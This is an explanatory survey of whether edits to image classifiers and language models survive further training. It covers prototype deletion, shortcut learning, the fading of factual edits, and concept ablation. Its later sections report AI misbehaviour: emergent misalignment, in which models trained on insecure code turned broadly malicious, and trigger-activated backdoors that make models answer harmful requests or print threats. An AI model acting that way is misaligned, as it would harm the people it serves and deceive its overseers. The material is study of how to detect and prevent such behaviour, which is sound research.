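To test the method with real users, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species. They asked people on a crowdsourcing site to remove every prototype that responded only to a square. The results cover 31 people. Another 20 finished the task, but the researchers rejected their work because they missed nearly all the clearest cases or removed too many unrelated prototypes.

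The 31 participants took 33.6 minutes on average and removed about 81 prototypes each. The researchers then used four methods to apply each participant's choices. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for accuracy.

| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
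| Set the weights to zero, then retrain with a penalty | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

Proto-RSet was clearly faster than ProtoPDebug and more predictable. But removing the square prototypes did not improve the model's accuracy, which was measured on photographs without squares. That makes sense, because a prototype that detects squares has little effect when there are none, and Proto-RSet cannot learn better bird prototypes to replace it. The participants may also have removed some useful prototypes, since the researchers had found only 27 that were clearly about squares.

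A more direct test would put one species' square on a photograph of another species and check whether the model still misidentifies it. The edit should help on that test, but these accuracy figures can't show whether it does.

ProtoPDebug can learn new prototypes, which may explain why its results varied so much. It also left more of the old shortcut in place. The researchers looked for square prototypes in the models edited using the choices of one participant who had found all 27 clear cases. They found 21 with ProtoPDebug and 7 with Proto-RSet. These were 6.3% and 0.5% of the prototypes in use, but the percentages exaggerate the difference because ProtoPDebug's model apparently used only about 330 prototypes and Proto-RSet's about 1,400. The participant had overlooked Proto-RSet's 7 and could still have removed them, but pointing out ProtoPDebug's 21 would not have guaranteed their removal.

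### A prototype the model could not do without

Donnelly and colleagues also edited a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven types, some of them cancerous. They judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either focused outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Proto-RSet removed nine of them, and test accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. It reported that every acceptable model needed the tenth. When the researchers deleted that prototype anyway, along with the other nine, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

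They present this as the program detecting an unreasonable request. The warning is useful, but it only measures how much the model depends on a prototype, and a model can depend heavily on a shortcut. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so a shortcut that works on one set will probably work on the other. As with the asthma effect, there can be good reason to remove something that helps a model fit its data. In the study with coloured squares, the researchers themselves raised the loss limit from 10% to 20% above the minimum, because training loss is a poorer guide when the training data contain a shortcut.

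The prototype was indispensable only while the model was limited to its original 21. The researchers took 25 more candidates from random parts of the training images, and 9 of these mainly showed background. After they removed those 9 and all 10 of the original targets, the model's accuracy was the same as before any editing.

This is encouraging because the remaining 27 prototypes all seemed to show the lesion. It is not conclusive, because a deep network's encoding of one region usually also reflects the area around it. A prototype that appears to show a lesion could still carry some information about the background, much as a concept's value can carry information that its name doesn't suggest.

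### Blocking a prototype or blocking what it shows

How each method's edit can fail depends on what the edit applies to. Proto-RSet's edit applies to a particular prototype, whatever that prototype shows, while ProtoPDebug's applies to any prototype that matches a particular appearance.

| Edit | Can the same shortcut return? | Can a different one replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the prototype and retrain the others | Yes, through any of them | Yes |
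| Forbid its appearance with a forgetting loss and retrain | Less easily, while the penalty stays in the loss | Yes, until someone notices it and forbids it too |
| Remove it with Proto-RSet | Only through an existing prototype that nobody removed | Only if an existing prototype already matches it |

Proto-RSet's protection depends on the rest of the network staying frozen. If developers later retrained the prototypes, one of them could learn the deleted shortcut despite the zero weight on the old prototype. The forgetting loss is designed for retraining, but developers have to keep the list of forbidden patches and include the penalty in every later round. They could combine the two methods, using Proto-RSet for quick corrections and a forgetting loss for any later retraining.

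### How fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

Neither method prevents a new shortcut from taking over when training resumes. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) measured how serious this can be. They trained new models with methods meant to reduce shortcuts, rather than editing trained models, but the training data encourages shortcuts in the same way in both cases.

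The UrbanCars dataset consists of composite pictures, each with a car in the middle, a background, and another object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to classify the car as a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. In training, the background and the object each match the car's type in 95% of the pictures. Neither matches in only 0.25% of them.

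An ordinary network correctly classified 97.6% of pictures with the usual mix. Some of the other methods receive labels for the background, the object or both. One of these, domain-independent training, in effect learns a separate classifier for each kind of background or object. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the background, the object or both did not match the car.

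| Labels the method received | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Object | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Background and object | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

With labels for the background alone, the method removed the reliance on the background but more than doubled the loss from a misleading object. Among pictures with the same background, the object still matches the car 95% of the time, so it becomes the easiest cue left. With labels for the object alone, the reverse happened. All four of the label-based methods that Li and colleagues tested strengthened whichever shortcut had no labels.

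Fixing only one shortcut still helped. When both cues were misleading, accuracy fell by 69.2 points with ordinary training, but by only 25.2 or 35.8 points with domain-independent training that used one set of labels, depending on which set. The other three methods also improved on ordinary training, though sometimes by only a few points. Removing both shortcuts lowered accuracy on the usual mix from 97.6% to 89.0%.

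The timing of an inspection also matters. After one pass through the training data, the ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of pictures and the object in 60.6%. After a second pass, both figures were about 71%. The JTT method finds the pictures that an early version of the network gets wrong and trains a new network with more weight on them. With the early network taken from the first pass, the loss from a misleading background shrank to 8.1 points and the loss from a misleading object grew to 13.3. With the one from the second pass, the losses were 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 for the object. A person who inspects prototypes at a single point in training could likewise find one shortcut and miss another that is about to matter more.

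Li and colleagues report the same pattern on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to every test picture cut one standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on pictures with altered textures made the network rely less on texture, but it also increased the watermark's boost to carton recognition from 30 to 36 percentage points. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so that increase amounts to three pictures, and the evidence from UrbanCars is much stronger.

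Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each known kind of shortcut, using pictures in which that cue has been altered. Another classifier then sets each layer's weight for a new picture. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with 96.7% accuracy on the usual mix. The method needs no labels for individual pictures, but people have to know which kinds of shortcut to expect. The appendix to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* describes an attempt to do without that knowledge by using two extra networks, each meant to discover a different shortcut. The resulting model relied slightly more on both shortcuts than the ordinary one.

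### What carries over to agents

These classifiers label fixed sets of pictures and take no actions, so the experiments can't show what an agent would pursue after an edit. But the ProtoPDebug experiments include retraining, which most studies of edited agents lack. After each correction, the network trained further on the original pictures, where the shortcut still predicted the right answer. The bird results suggest that a strong penalty can usually keep a known shortcut from returning under those conditions, but that people should expect to find new ones.

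However, the penalty was in force throughout that training. Bontempelli and colleagues do not report any further training without it, so the results can't show whether the networks would have kept the new prototypes on their own.

The labels in these datasets were also correct. A network that recognised the bird itself could get as low a classification loss as one that relied on the background, so the penalty only had to steer training from one low-loss solution to another. The same would be true in CoinRun. In the boat race CoastRunners, where circling in the lagoon earned more than finishing the course, a penalty would have to outweigh the reward for as long as training continued.

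How long a deletion lasts will depend on what the agent can still learn. The SCoBots compute their concepts with fixed functions, so training can't rebuild a deleted input inside another concept. An agent that learned its own prototypes from the screen could rebuild it, as the bird classifiers could.

UrbanCars also suggests testing edited agents on levels where each suspected cue is misleading by itself and on levels where several are misleading together. Changing one cue at a time would have made several of the methods look successful, and only the other tests showed what they had made worse. Testing agents this way is harder than testing image classifiers, because an edited agent may reach situations that the old one never saw, with shortcuts that nobody thought to include.

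## Editing language models and then training them further

Bontempelli and colleagues kept applying a penalty while their bird classifiers continued to train. In several studies of language models, researchers edited a trained model, trained it further without that protection, and checked how much of the edit remained. The drawback is that these edits change a neural network's weights directly, so there are no readable rules to show what else changed.

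### Deleting the neurons behind a concept

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the same task.

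In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, this pruning cut the F1 score from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915, and eight raised it to 0.928.

Part of the concept seemed to have moved to earlier layers. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of the neurons most responsive to place names, at 22%, and layer 4 had 14%. After retraining, the last layer had 9% and layer 4 had 20%. These figures are hard to interpret alone, because responsiveness is scored by a neuron's rank within the model. Once pruning removes the top half, other neurons move up in rank whether or not they have learned anything.

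Individual neurons provide more convincing evidence. Before pruning, the words that most activated one neuron in layer 5 included "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes of retraining, "Egyptian" was still among them, along with "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". Lo and colleagues suggest that a deleted concept tends to move to neurons that already responded to something similar, though they caution that the relationship is unclear.

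The design made relearning almost inevitable. The task was to label names, including place names, so the training loss stayed high until the model could recognise places again. An expert who deletes a shortcut, by contrast, hopes the model can do well without it.

The deletion was also far from precise. F1 on place names fell to 0.049, about the same as the score on all names. When the researchers instead removed the half of the network most tied to people's names, the overall score fell to 0.037. Removing any half of this network might have had the same effect, but they tested random pruning only on another model, DistilGPT2. The table shows DistilGPT2's F1 scores.

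| Stage | Place-name neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After two passes of retraining | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After eight passes | 0.507 | 0.453 |

Random pruning halved the score, while removing the supposedly crucial neurons lowered it by about a tenth. Lo and colleagues take the slower recovery after random pruning as a sign that rapid relearning is specific to concept neurons. A simpler explanation is that the targeted pruning did less damage. After further training, the model scored well above its original level, so it was probably still improving at the task in general.

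It is also unclear whether the concept came back from traces in the remaining neurons or the model learned it afresh. A comparison with a model that never had the concept would help. *Lost but not erased* (2026) makes this comparison with speech models trained on German and then on French. When trained on German again, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never encountered it, so some of the German had survived. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), damaged parts of a language model regained their old functions after retraining on clean data.

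### How an editor changes one fact

Factual editing is much more precise. It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object ("Marie Curie", "discovered", "radium") and replaces the object, for example with "krypton". Researchers often use false facts so they can tell whether an answer comes from the edit.

Simply training the model on the new fact has large side effects. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) reports that, in tests on the GPT-J model, this always installed the new fact but led to wrong answers on nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring facts. The paper introduces an alternative called ROME.

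ROME starts by locating the fact in the model. The researchers add noise to the subject's name so that the model stops giving the right answer, then restore its internal states one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. The most important states were in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject.

ROME then treats a weight matrix W in one of those layers as a memory. When the model reads "Marie Curie", W receives a list of numbers k, called the key, and returns Wk. The method searches for an output v that would make the model answer "krypton", and adds to W the matrix

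Δ = (v − Wk)qᵀ, where qᵀk = 1.

For Marie Curie, the matrix now returns (W + Δ)k = v. For any other key x, its output changes by (v − Wk) times the number qᵀx. ROME uses statistics from a large body of text to choose a q that keeps this number small for other subjects. Δ has rank one, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this to identify the edited layer.

MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit adds the constraint that a change Δ must leave the output the same for a large sample of existing keys, which means Δ lies in the null space of those keys.

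*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layer where tracing locates a fact poorly predicts which layer is best to edit, so the locating step matters less than it first seemed.

Researchers usually test an edit immediately after making it. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) lists four common checks, which are whether the model gives the new answer, gives it to reworded questions, leaves unrelated answers alone, and draws the right conclusions from the new fact. Other studies make many edits in sequence. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) found that the general abilities of models edited with AlphaEdit declined gradually over 10,000 edits but did not collapse. Yang et al. (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, report sustaining 100,000 edits with a more careful form of fine-tuning, and editing models of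 72 billion parameters. *ForgetBench* (2026) tracks how well a model retains each edit as later ones accumulate. But an edit that survives other edits may not survive training on a different task.

### Edited facts and known facts

In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) compared 50 facts edited into GPT-2 XL with 100 that it already knew. They made most of the edits one at a time, but used MEMIT to make ten at once. They then trained each edited version of the model on web text, other factual statements, film reviews or instructions. They removed training text that shared important words with the facts, so the remaining text should not have contradicted the edits.

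The edited facts generally faded more than the known ones. The researchers repeated the instruction training with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table shows how many facts of each kind the model could still recall afterwards. MALMEN uses a second network to calculate the weight changes.

| Editing method | Edited facts | Known facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
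| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

Editing had already reduced the share of known facts to about 80%, so the later training removed almost none of them. The edited facts all started at 100%. Even with MALMEN, the model therefore lost nearly a fifth of its edits, although the final figures for known and edited facts look equal.

In GPT-2 XL, answers edited in with ROME faded faster than known facts during further training, even though they started with a higher probability (above 99%, compared with about 60%). In one example, the researchers edited the model to answer that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5. The probability of "Apple" fell from 0.992 after the edit to 0.049 after just over one pass through the web text. The most likely answer was then "Intel", and the original answer, "Microsoft", was not among the top three. Related words like this, rather than the original answer, usually replaced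 lost edits.

### A larger comparison

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026, first posted in 2025), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later training. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and received 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits through MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, which uses a second network. Most were then trained on commonsense questions unrelated to the edits.

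The table shows the percentage of successful edits for 1,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while LoRA freezes them and trains small added matrices.

| Editing method and model | Before further training | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.10 | 84.53 | 98.74 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 77.85 | 43.51 | 81.22 |
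| MEMIT, Llama 2 | 51.38 | 46.52 | 10.22 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.31 | 84.74 | 98.98 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 93.13 | 54.52 | 24.74 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 | 93.23 | 50.45 | 24.36 |

Cheng and colleagues say the largest drop they found was AlphaEdit's on Llama 2, from 93.23% to 50.45%, but full fine-tuning lowered the figure for the same edits to 24.36%.

In GPT-J, by contrast, nearly all the edits survived full fine-tuning. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's success rate rose slightly. The researchers suggest that edits made together can interfere with one another, so erasing one can let another work. Full fine-tuning was the least destructive treatment for one model and the most destructive for another, so an expert can't assume that a result from one model will hold for the next.

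They also suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because the method puts its changes where they do not affect the model's existing outputs, so later training may be able to overwrite them without raising the loss. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

### Losing an edit that is still in the weights

The LoRA results show that an edit can stop working even if further training doesn't overwrite it. The edited weights stayed frozen, yet AlphaEdit's success rate on Llama 2 fell by more than 40 percentage points. The added matrices must have counteracted the edits or changed the computation around them.

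ROME's formula shows one way this could happen. Suppose later training changes the layers before the edited one, so that "Marie Curie" produces a slightly different key, k′. The edit then contributes (v − Wk) multiplied by qᵀk′. If this factor drops from 1 to 0.4, the edit loses 60% of its strength, even though Δ is unchanged.

Changes in later layers can matter too. Wen and Zhang edited the first layer of GPT-2 XL, then froze the early layers and trained only the rest, so neither the key nor the edited matrix could change. The edits still survived better when they froze more of the 48 layers, and survived as well as the known facts only when training was limited to layers after the 40th. Later layers evidently have to keep responding to the edited output in the same way.

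Cheng and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this, but it may come from a mix-up between models. They write that with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, 90.55% worked after training all layers, 57.80% after training only the edited layers, and 60.30% after training only the others, which would mean that freezing part of the model made the edits less durable. But in their main results, 90.55% is the figure for GPT-2 XL, and the figures for Llama 2 after training all layers are between 48.60% and 56.90%. If the models were mixed up, freezing the edited layers helped a little, but training the other layers still caused most of the edit failures.

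### Old answers under new ones

Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing the old fact, because the model rarely returns to it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, present strong evidence against this. They looked for weights that they could set to zero to undo edits. They trained a mask, which is a list of such weights, on 3,000 edits and applied it to 1,700 edits not used in training.

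GPT-2 XL edited with ROME preferred the original answer to the new one in 0.2% of cases. Applying the mask, which removed 10% of the edited layer's weights, raised this to 82% in unseen cases. Across three models and two editing methods, the rate with the mask was between 68% and 82%. The mask also restored the original model's top answer in 60% to 78% of cases.

The mask had never been trained on these facts, so most of the information about them must still have been in the model. The unseen facts involved the same ten relations as the training facts and many of the same answers, so the mask could have got some right by favouring common answers, but that seems unlikely to explain so many exact matches.

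Holmov and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the new answer about 35 times its usual size. Later attention layers, which combine information from different words, then relied heavily on this signal, while other parts of the network continued to process the original fact. When the researchers kept the mask on during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that ROME depends on this mechanism.

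An edit can also leave content behind because the editor found only part of it. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026), researchers switched off the 23 neurons they had linked to Van Gogh in an image generator, and his style disappeared. But when they switched off 14 neurons linked to dogs, the model could still draw dogs.

### Edits followed by training on a reward

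In the studies described so far, the later training used fixed examples. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) also trained edited models on a reward, with PPO, the same algorithm used to train the SCoBots. Their study is therefore the closest of these to retraining an edited agent.

One of their edits made answers shorter. The researchers compared a model's internal activity on prompts that asked for brief answers and prompts that asked for long ones. The difference gave a direction d, scaled to length 1, and they strengthened it in the model's weights:

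W′ = W + a·ddᵀW,

where a sets the strength in each layer. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, answers to prompts asking for a brief summary fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens on average. (A token is a word or part of one.)

After training on a reward, the average was 59.4 tokens, so the edit had lasted. Unedited models given the same training averaged 95.9, so most of the brevity did not come from the reward training. This also suggests the reward did not favour longer answers to such prompts. Much as in the CoinRun example, the edit therefore did not conflict with the reward.

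Training on example answers gave less consistent results. The average answer length rose only to 68.6 tokens, and the three Llama models' answers stayed as short as before or got shorter. But Qwen3's answers returned most of the way to their original length, and SOLAR's returned fully.

Even in those cases, the edit remained in the weights, and further training reversed at most 0.79% of it in any run. Glass and colleagues conclude that further training restored the old behaviour in other ways, which they did not identify. A developer who checks only whether the edit is still in the weights could therefore wrongly conclude that it still works.

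A second edit suppressed a behaviour that the models had learned earlier. Further training on examples removed 69% of the edit's effect on average, although only about one example in a thousand showed the old behaviour. Further training on a reward removed 2%, and the reward favoured the old behaviour in a similarly small share of prompts. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the researchers do not attribute the difference to the training method.

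One possible reason is that a reward can reinforce only behaviour the model produces, while examples can include behaviour it has stopped producing. In the simple model of the edited Seaquest program, the pressure on a rule was proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of following it. After this edit, the old behaviour appeared in about 6% of test cases, so p(1 − p) was about 0.06, compared with 0.25 when both behaviours are equally likely. The pressure on such an edit would start weak and grow as the old behaviour became more common. The reward training lasted only about 420 steps, so a longer run might have had a larger effect.

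### Three causes of loss

These experiments point to three different reasons why an edit may not last, and an expert would need a different remedy for each.

DistilBERT could not label place names without recognising them, so retraining on that task had to restore the concept in some form. An agent is under the same pressure to relearn a behaviour that the expert removed if its reward still favours that behaviour. This would happen to the edited boat in CoastRunners and probably to the diver rule in Seaquest. Better editing can't remove this pressure, so the expert has to change the reward or keep the edit in force during training.

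An agent whose reward was right all along, as in CoinRun, does not face this pressure.

**Training that disturbs the edit by accident.** This is the main danger for such an agent if the expert has edited a neural network. Wen and Zhang's models lost edits while training on text chosen to be unrelated to those edits. Similarly, an edited CoinRun agent could lose its preference for the coin while it learned to jump more accurately. The reward on the original levels would not correct this.

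When language models lost an edit during further training, they often gave a related answer instead of the edited one. An agent that lost its edit might likewise start following some other feature of the end of the level rather than go back to running for the wall. Its training reward would look normal throughout, so the expert would have to repeat the separating tests to detect the change.

Readable policies make this danger easier to control, because the expert can freeze the edited test in a decision tree and check that its inputs still mean the same thing. But if the inputs come from a network that continues to train, their meaning could drift as a key does in ROME.

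Whether an agent still contains its old rules after an edit depends on the edit, not on the agent's reward. Action filters and the line added to the Seaquest program leave the old rules in place, while the edited Pong program and the Pong agents trained without the opponent contain none of them.

Content that an edit leaves in the model does no harm while the edit works, but it can make the old behaviour easier to recover. The risk is greatest when further training also rewards that behaviour, because training then pushes the model back towards it and most of what the behaviour requires is still there.

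An expert could separate the three causes with a few retraining runs. Training the edited agent on levels with neither a coin nor an end wall, for a reward unrelated to both, would show how much of the edit disappears by accident. Training it on the original levels would show whether their reward makes more of the edit disappear. If the old behaviour returns much faster than a similar agent learns it for the first time, that would suggest the edit had left part of the old policy in place.

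## Removing concepts while a language model is being trained

Researchers can also block a concept while a language model is training, so that the model learns without it. The Pong agents likewise trained with the opponent removed from their inputs, and the forgetting loss for image prototypes remained active during retraining. But a language model has no list of named inputs to delete from, so researchers first have to find the concept inside the network.

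### Finding a readable feature

As a language model reads, each of its layers represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A single number in the list usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder, which Beigi and colleagues used to split up a reward, can also break an activation into parts that people can often understand. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation x as

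x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + error.

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. The constant b is the same for every word. Training keeps the error small. It also keeps the total size of the f's small, so most of them are zero for any given word. Marks and colleagues' autoencoders had 64 features for every number in the activation, and still left 1% to 15% of the variation unexplained.

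Researchers ablate a feature by setting its f to zero and leaving the other terms, including the error, unchanged. To work out what the feature represents, a person reads the passages where its f is highest and checks which words become more or less likely when it is ablated.

Some methods do without an autoencoder and find a direction by comparing activations with and without the concept. If h is the activation and v is a direction of length 1, projecting v out gives

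h′ = h − (h · v)v.

For example, if h is (5, 0) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h · v is 3 and h′ is (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along v. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies this at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers could otherwise add the concept back. In one of its tests, the number of answers with an unwanted kind of response fell from 21 of 50 to 9. Removing a random direction instead reduced it only to 19, so general damage to the model did not cause the drop to 9.

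### A classifier that learned gender

Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features in an editing method called SHIFT. They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted every label, and nothing in the labels showed that the intended task was to recognise professions.

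The researchers estimated how much setting each feature to zero would affect the classifier's performance, and used these estimates to choose 67 features to inspect. They judged 55 of these irrelevant to the task, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women, and removed them. They then trained the edited classifier further on the same biographies.

The table shows results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. If a classifier ignored gender, its answers would match gender about half the time. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

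| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| With 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| With 55 features removed, chosen using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| With 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
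| Using named concepts instead | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are the same size, we can use these figures to calculate the classifier's accuracy on people who fitted the training pattern and on those who didn't. Before the edit, it correctly classified 99.3% of male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses. Removing the features changed these accuracies to 92.5% and 84.5%, and further training raised them to 95.1% and 91.1%.

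During the further training, gender still predicted every label, as it had the first time, yet the classifier did not go back to using it. The 55 features stayed blocked, and the classifier could still recognise professions from the remaining features, unlike DistilBERT, which could not do its task without the deleted concepts.

Choosing features by reading them also worked at least as well as choosing them with balanced labels, which an expert usually wouldn't have. The researchers could not do the same with individual neurons because they found almost none interpretable. But they had set up the gender shortcut themselves, so they knew what to look for. Someone who didn't know might miss some of these features.

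SHIFT is more than two years old, and Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, have since automated the search for misleading features. They report that worst-group accuracy reached the task's ceiling on chest X-rays where a misleading cue was correlated with the diagnosis.

### Lifting the block after training

SHIFT leaves the unwanted features out of the finished classifier. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed a temporary version in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). Their method blocks a concept while the model trains and removes the block afterward.

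*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers first fine-tune a copy of the model on the task and compare its activations with the original's. They split the differences into their main directions, or into sparse autoencoder features. A person or another model then reads the texts on which each direction or feature is strongest and selects the ones that represent the unwanted concept. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model with the selected directions projected out of its activations, usually at three layers spread through the network.

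One use is to counter emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the original example, in which a model trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The training examples were consistent with both a narrow lesson, to write insecure code, and a broad one, to be malicious. Blocking directions that represent malice should make the narrow lesson easier to learn than the broad one.

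According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Casademunt and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. The paper also reports a better trade-off between reducing misalignment and preserving task performance. This trade-off matters because, as Riché and colleagues point out, a model that learned nothing from the training data would not become misaligned either.

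*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* criticises the method for needing new autoencoders and human interpretation for every model, and recommends stopping training early as a simpler safeguard. Riché and colleagues avoided both requirements by using the main directions of difference instead of autoencoders and having a language model, rather than a person, judge what they represented. Their version needs fewer resources, but the edit then depends on another model's judgement.

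### Why the timing matters

Deleting a concept from a finished model often works less well than removing it during training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) removed a misalignment direction from a model already trained on bad medical advice. Broad misalignment fell from about 21% to 10%, so about half of it remained. Removing a random direction instead left it near 22%, which shows that the misalignment direction mattered.

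*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) compares the two approaches directly. Setting four features to zero in a finished model left an unwanted behaviour at 88%. Setting them to zero during fine-tuning reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss of programming ability. The paper attributes the first result to other features that could also carry the behaviour. If so, training could presumably have used those features too, which makes the second result harder to explain.

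The projection removes v from h, so if later layers receive only h′, changing how much of v is in h affects neither those layers nor the training loss. Training therefore can't reduce the loss by strengthening the concept at that point, but it can still do so by strengthening anything else that helps.

A simplified version of the biography classifier shows why this can be better than deleting the concept later. Suppose its score is

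3ag + bp,

where g is 1 for women and −1 for men, and p is 1 for nurses and −1 for professors. Training adjusts the weights a and b, which start at zero, to bring the score close to p. The factor of 3 represents gender being easier to detect than profession. In the training data g always equals p, so any weights with 3a + b = 1 fit perfectly. Ordinary gradient descent on the squared error ends at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, because it changes the weight on the stronger signal faster.

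| Treatment | Contribution of gender | Contribution of profession | Score for a male nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Gender deleted after training | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gender blocked during training, then unblocked | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without an edit, the classifier misclassifies the male nurse as a professor. Deleting gender after training gives the right answer, but the score is so close to zero that a little noise could reverse it. The classifier had learned almost nothing about professions because gender was already enough to predict the labels. Blocking gender during training forces the classifier to put weight on profession, and its weight on gender is still zero after the block is removed.

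This example also suggests that further training without the block would not push the classifier towards gender, because it already fits its data. If the researchers had lifted the block early, when profession contributed only 0.6, further training would have added 0.36 from gender and 0.04 from profession. The male nurse's score would still be positive, at 0.28, but part of the shortcut would have returned. These are predictions, because Riché and colleagues do not report training their models further after lifting the block.

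A temporary block works best on a model that has not yet learned the shortcut. If the model already used gender, the block would stop training from changing a, which would stay at 0.3 while b rose to 1. Once the block was lifted, a would affect scores again, and the male nurse's score would fall to 0.1.

Researchers can also supply the unwanted concept during training, which Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues describe in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) as explaining the concept away. If researchers temporarily push the model towards flattery, for example, flattering training answers do less to make the model itself more flattering. The team tested this by teaching Llama 3.1 8B traits such as overconfidence and formality, altering the answers to 5% of the training prompts. Steering the model towards each trait during later training substantially reduced how much of it the model learned.

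### Mixed results in 2026

Later tests show that concept ablation can work very well, but not reliably. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, used it against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the prompt sets off. They found five features that changed in at least two of three backdoored models, then blocked these features while training models on data meant to install backdoors.

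The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's intended response in Qwen3-8B. The researchers used the first two behaviours to find the features, so the other two are better tests of whether the block works on new backdoors.

| Behaviour | Ordinary training | With the features blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 95.00% | 3.03% |
| Printing a threatening message | 100.00% | 0.00% |
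| Giving harmful advice for certain countries | 89.00% | 2.02% |
| Misjudging the sentiment of a text | 100.00% | 8.57% |

In Gemma 3 4B, however, blocking only reduced the country-specific advice from 32.32% to 29.20%. Backdoors that made models refuse harmless requests were also harder to prevent. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these refusal backdoors overlap with the models' ordinary safety behaviour. They say the method works best when a backdoor depends strongly on the shared features.

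Riché and colleagues compared concept ablation with several alternatives in nine setups, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each training set combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one setup, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on dangerous advice about extreme sports written in French. They wanted it to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

On average, other methods better balanced keeping the wanted trait with suppressing the unwanted one. The best results came from methods that supplied the unwanted trait during training, through a prompt, a steering direction or temporary extra weights. In one setup, a base version of Gemma 2 was trained on data that combined flattery with writing in capitals. Only the methods with temporary weights reduced the flattery, and they did so only partly.

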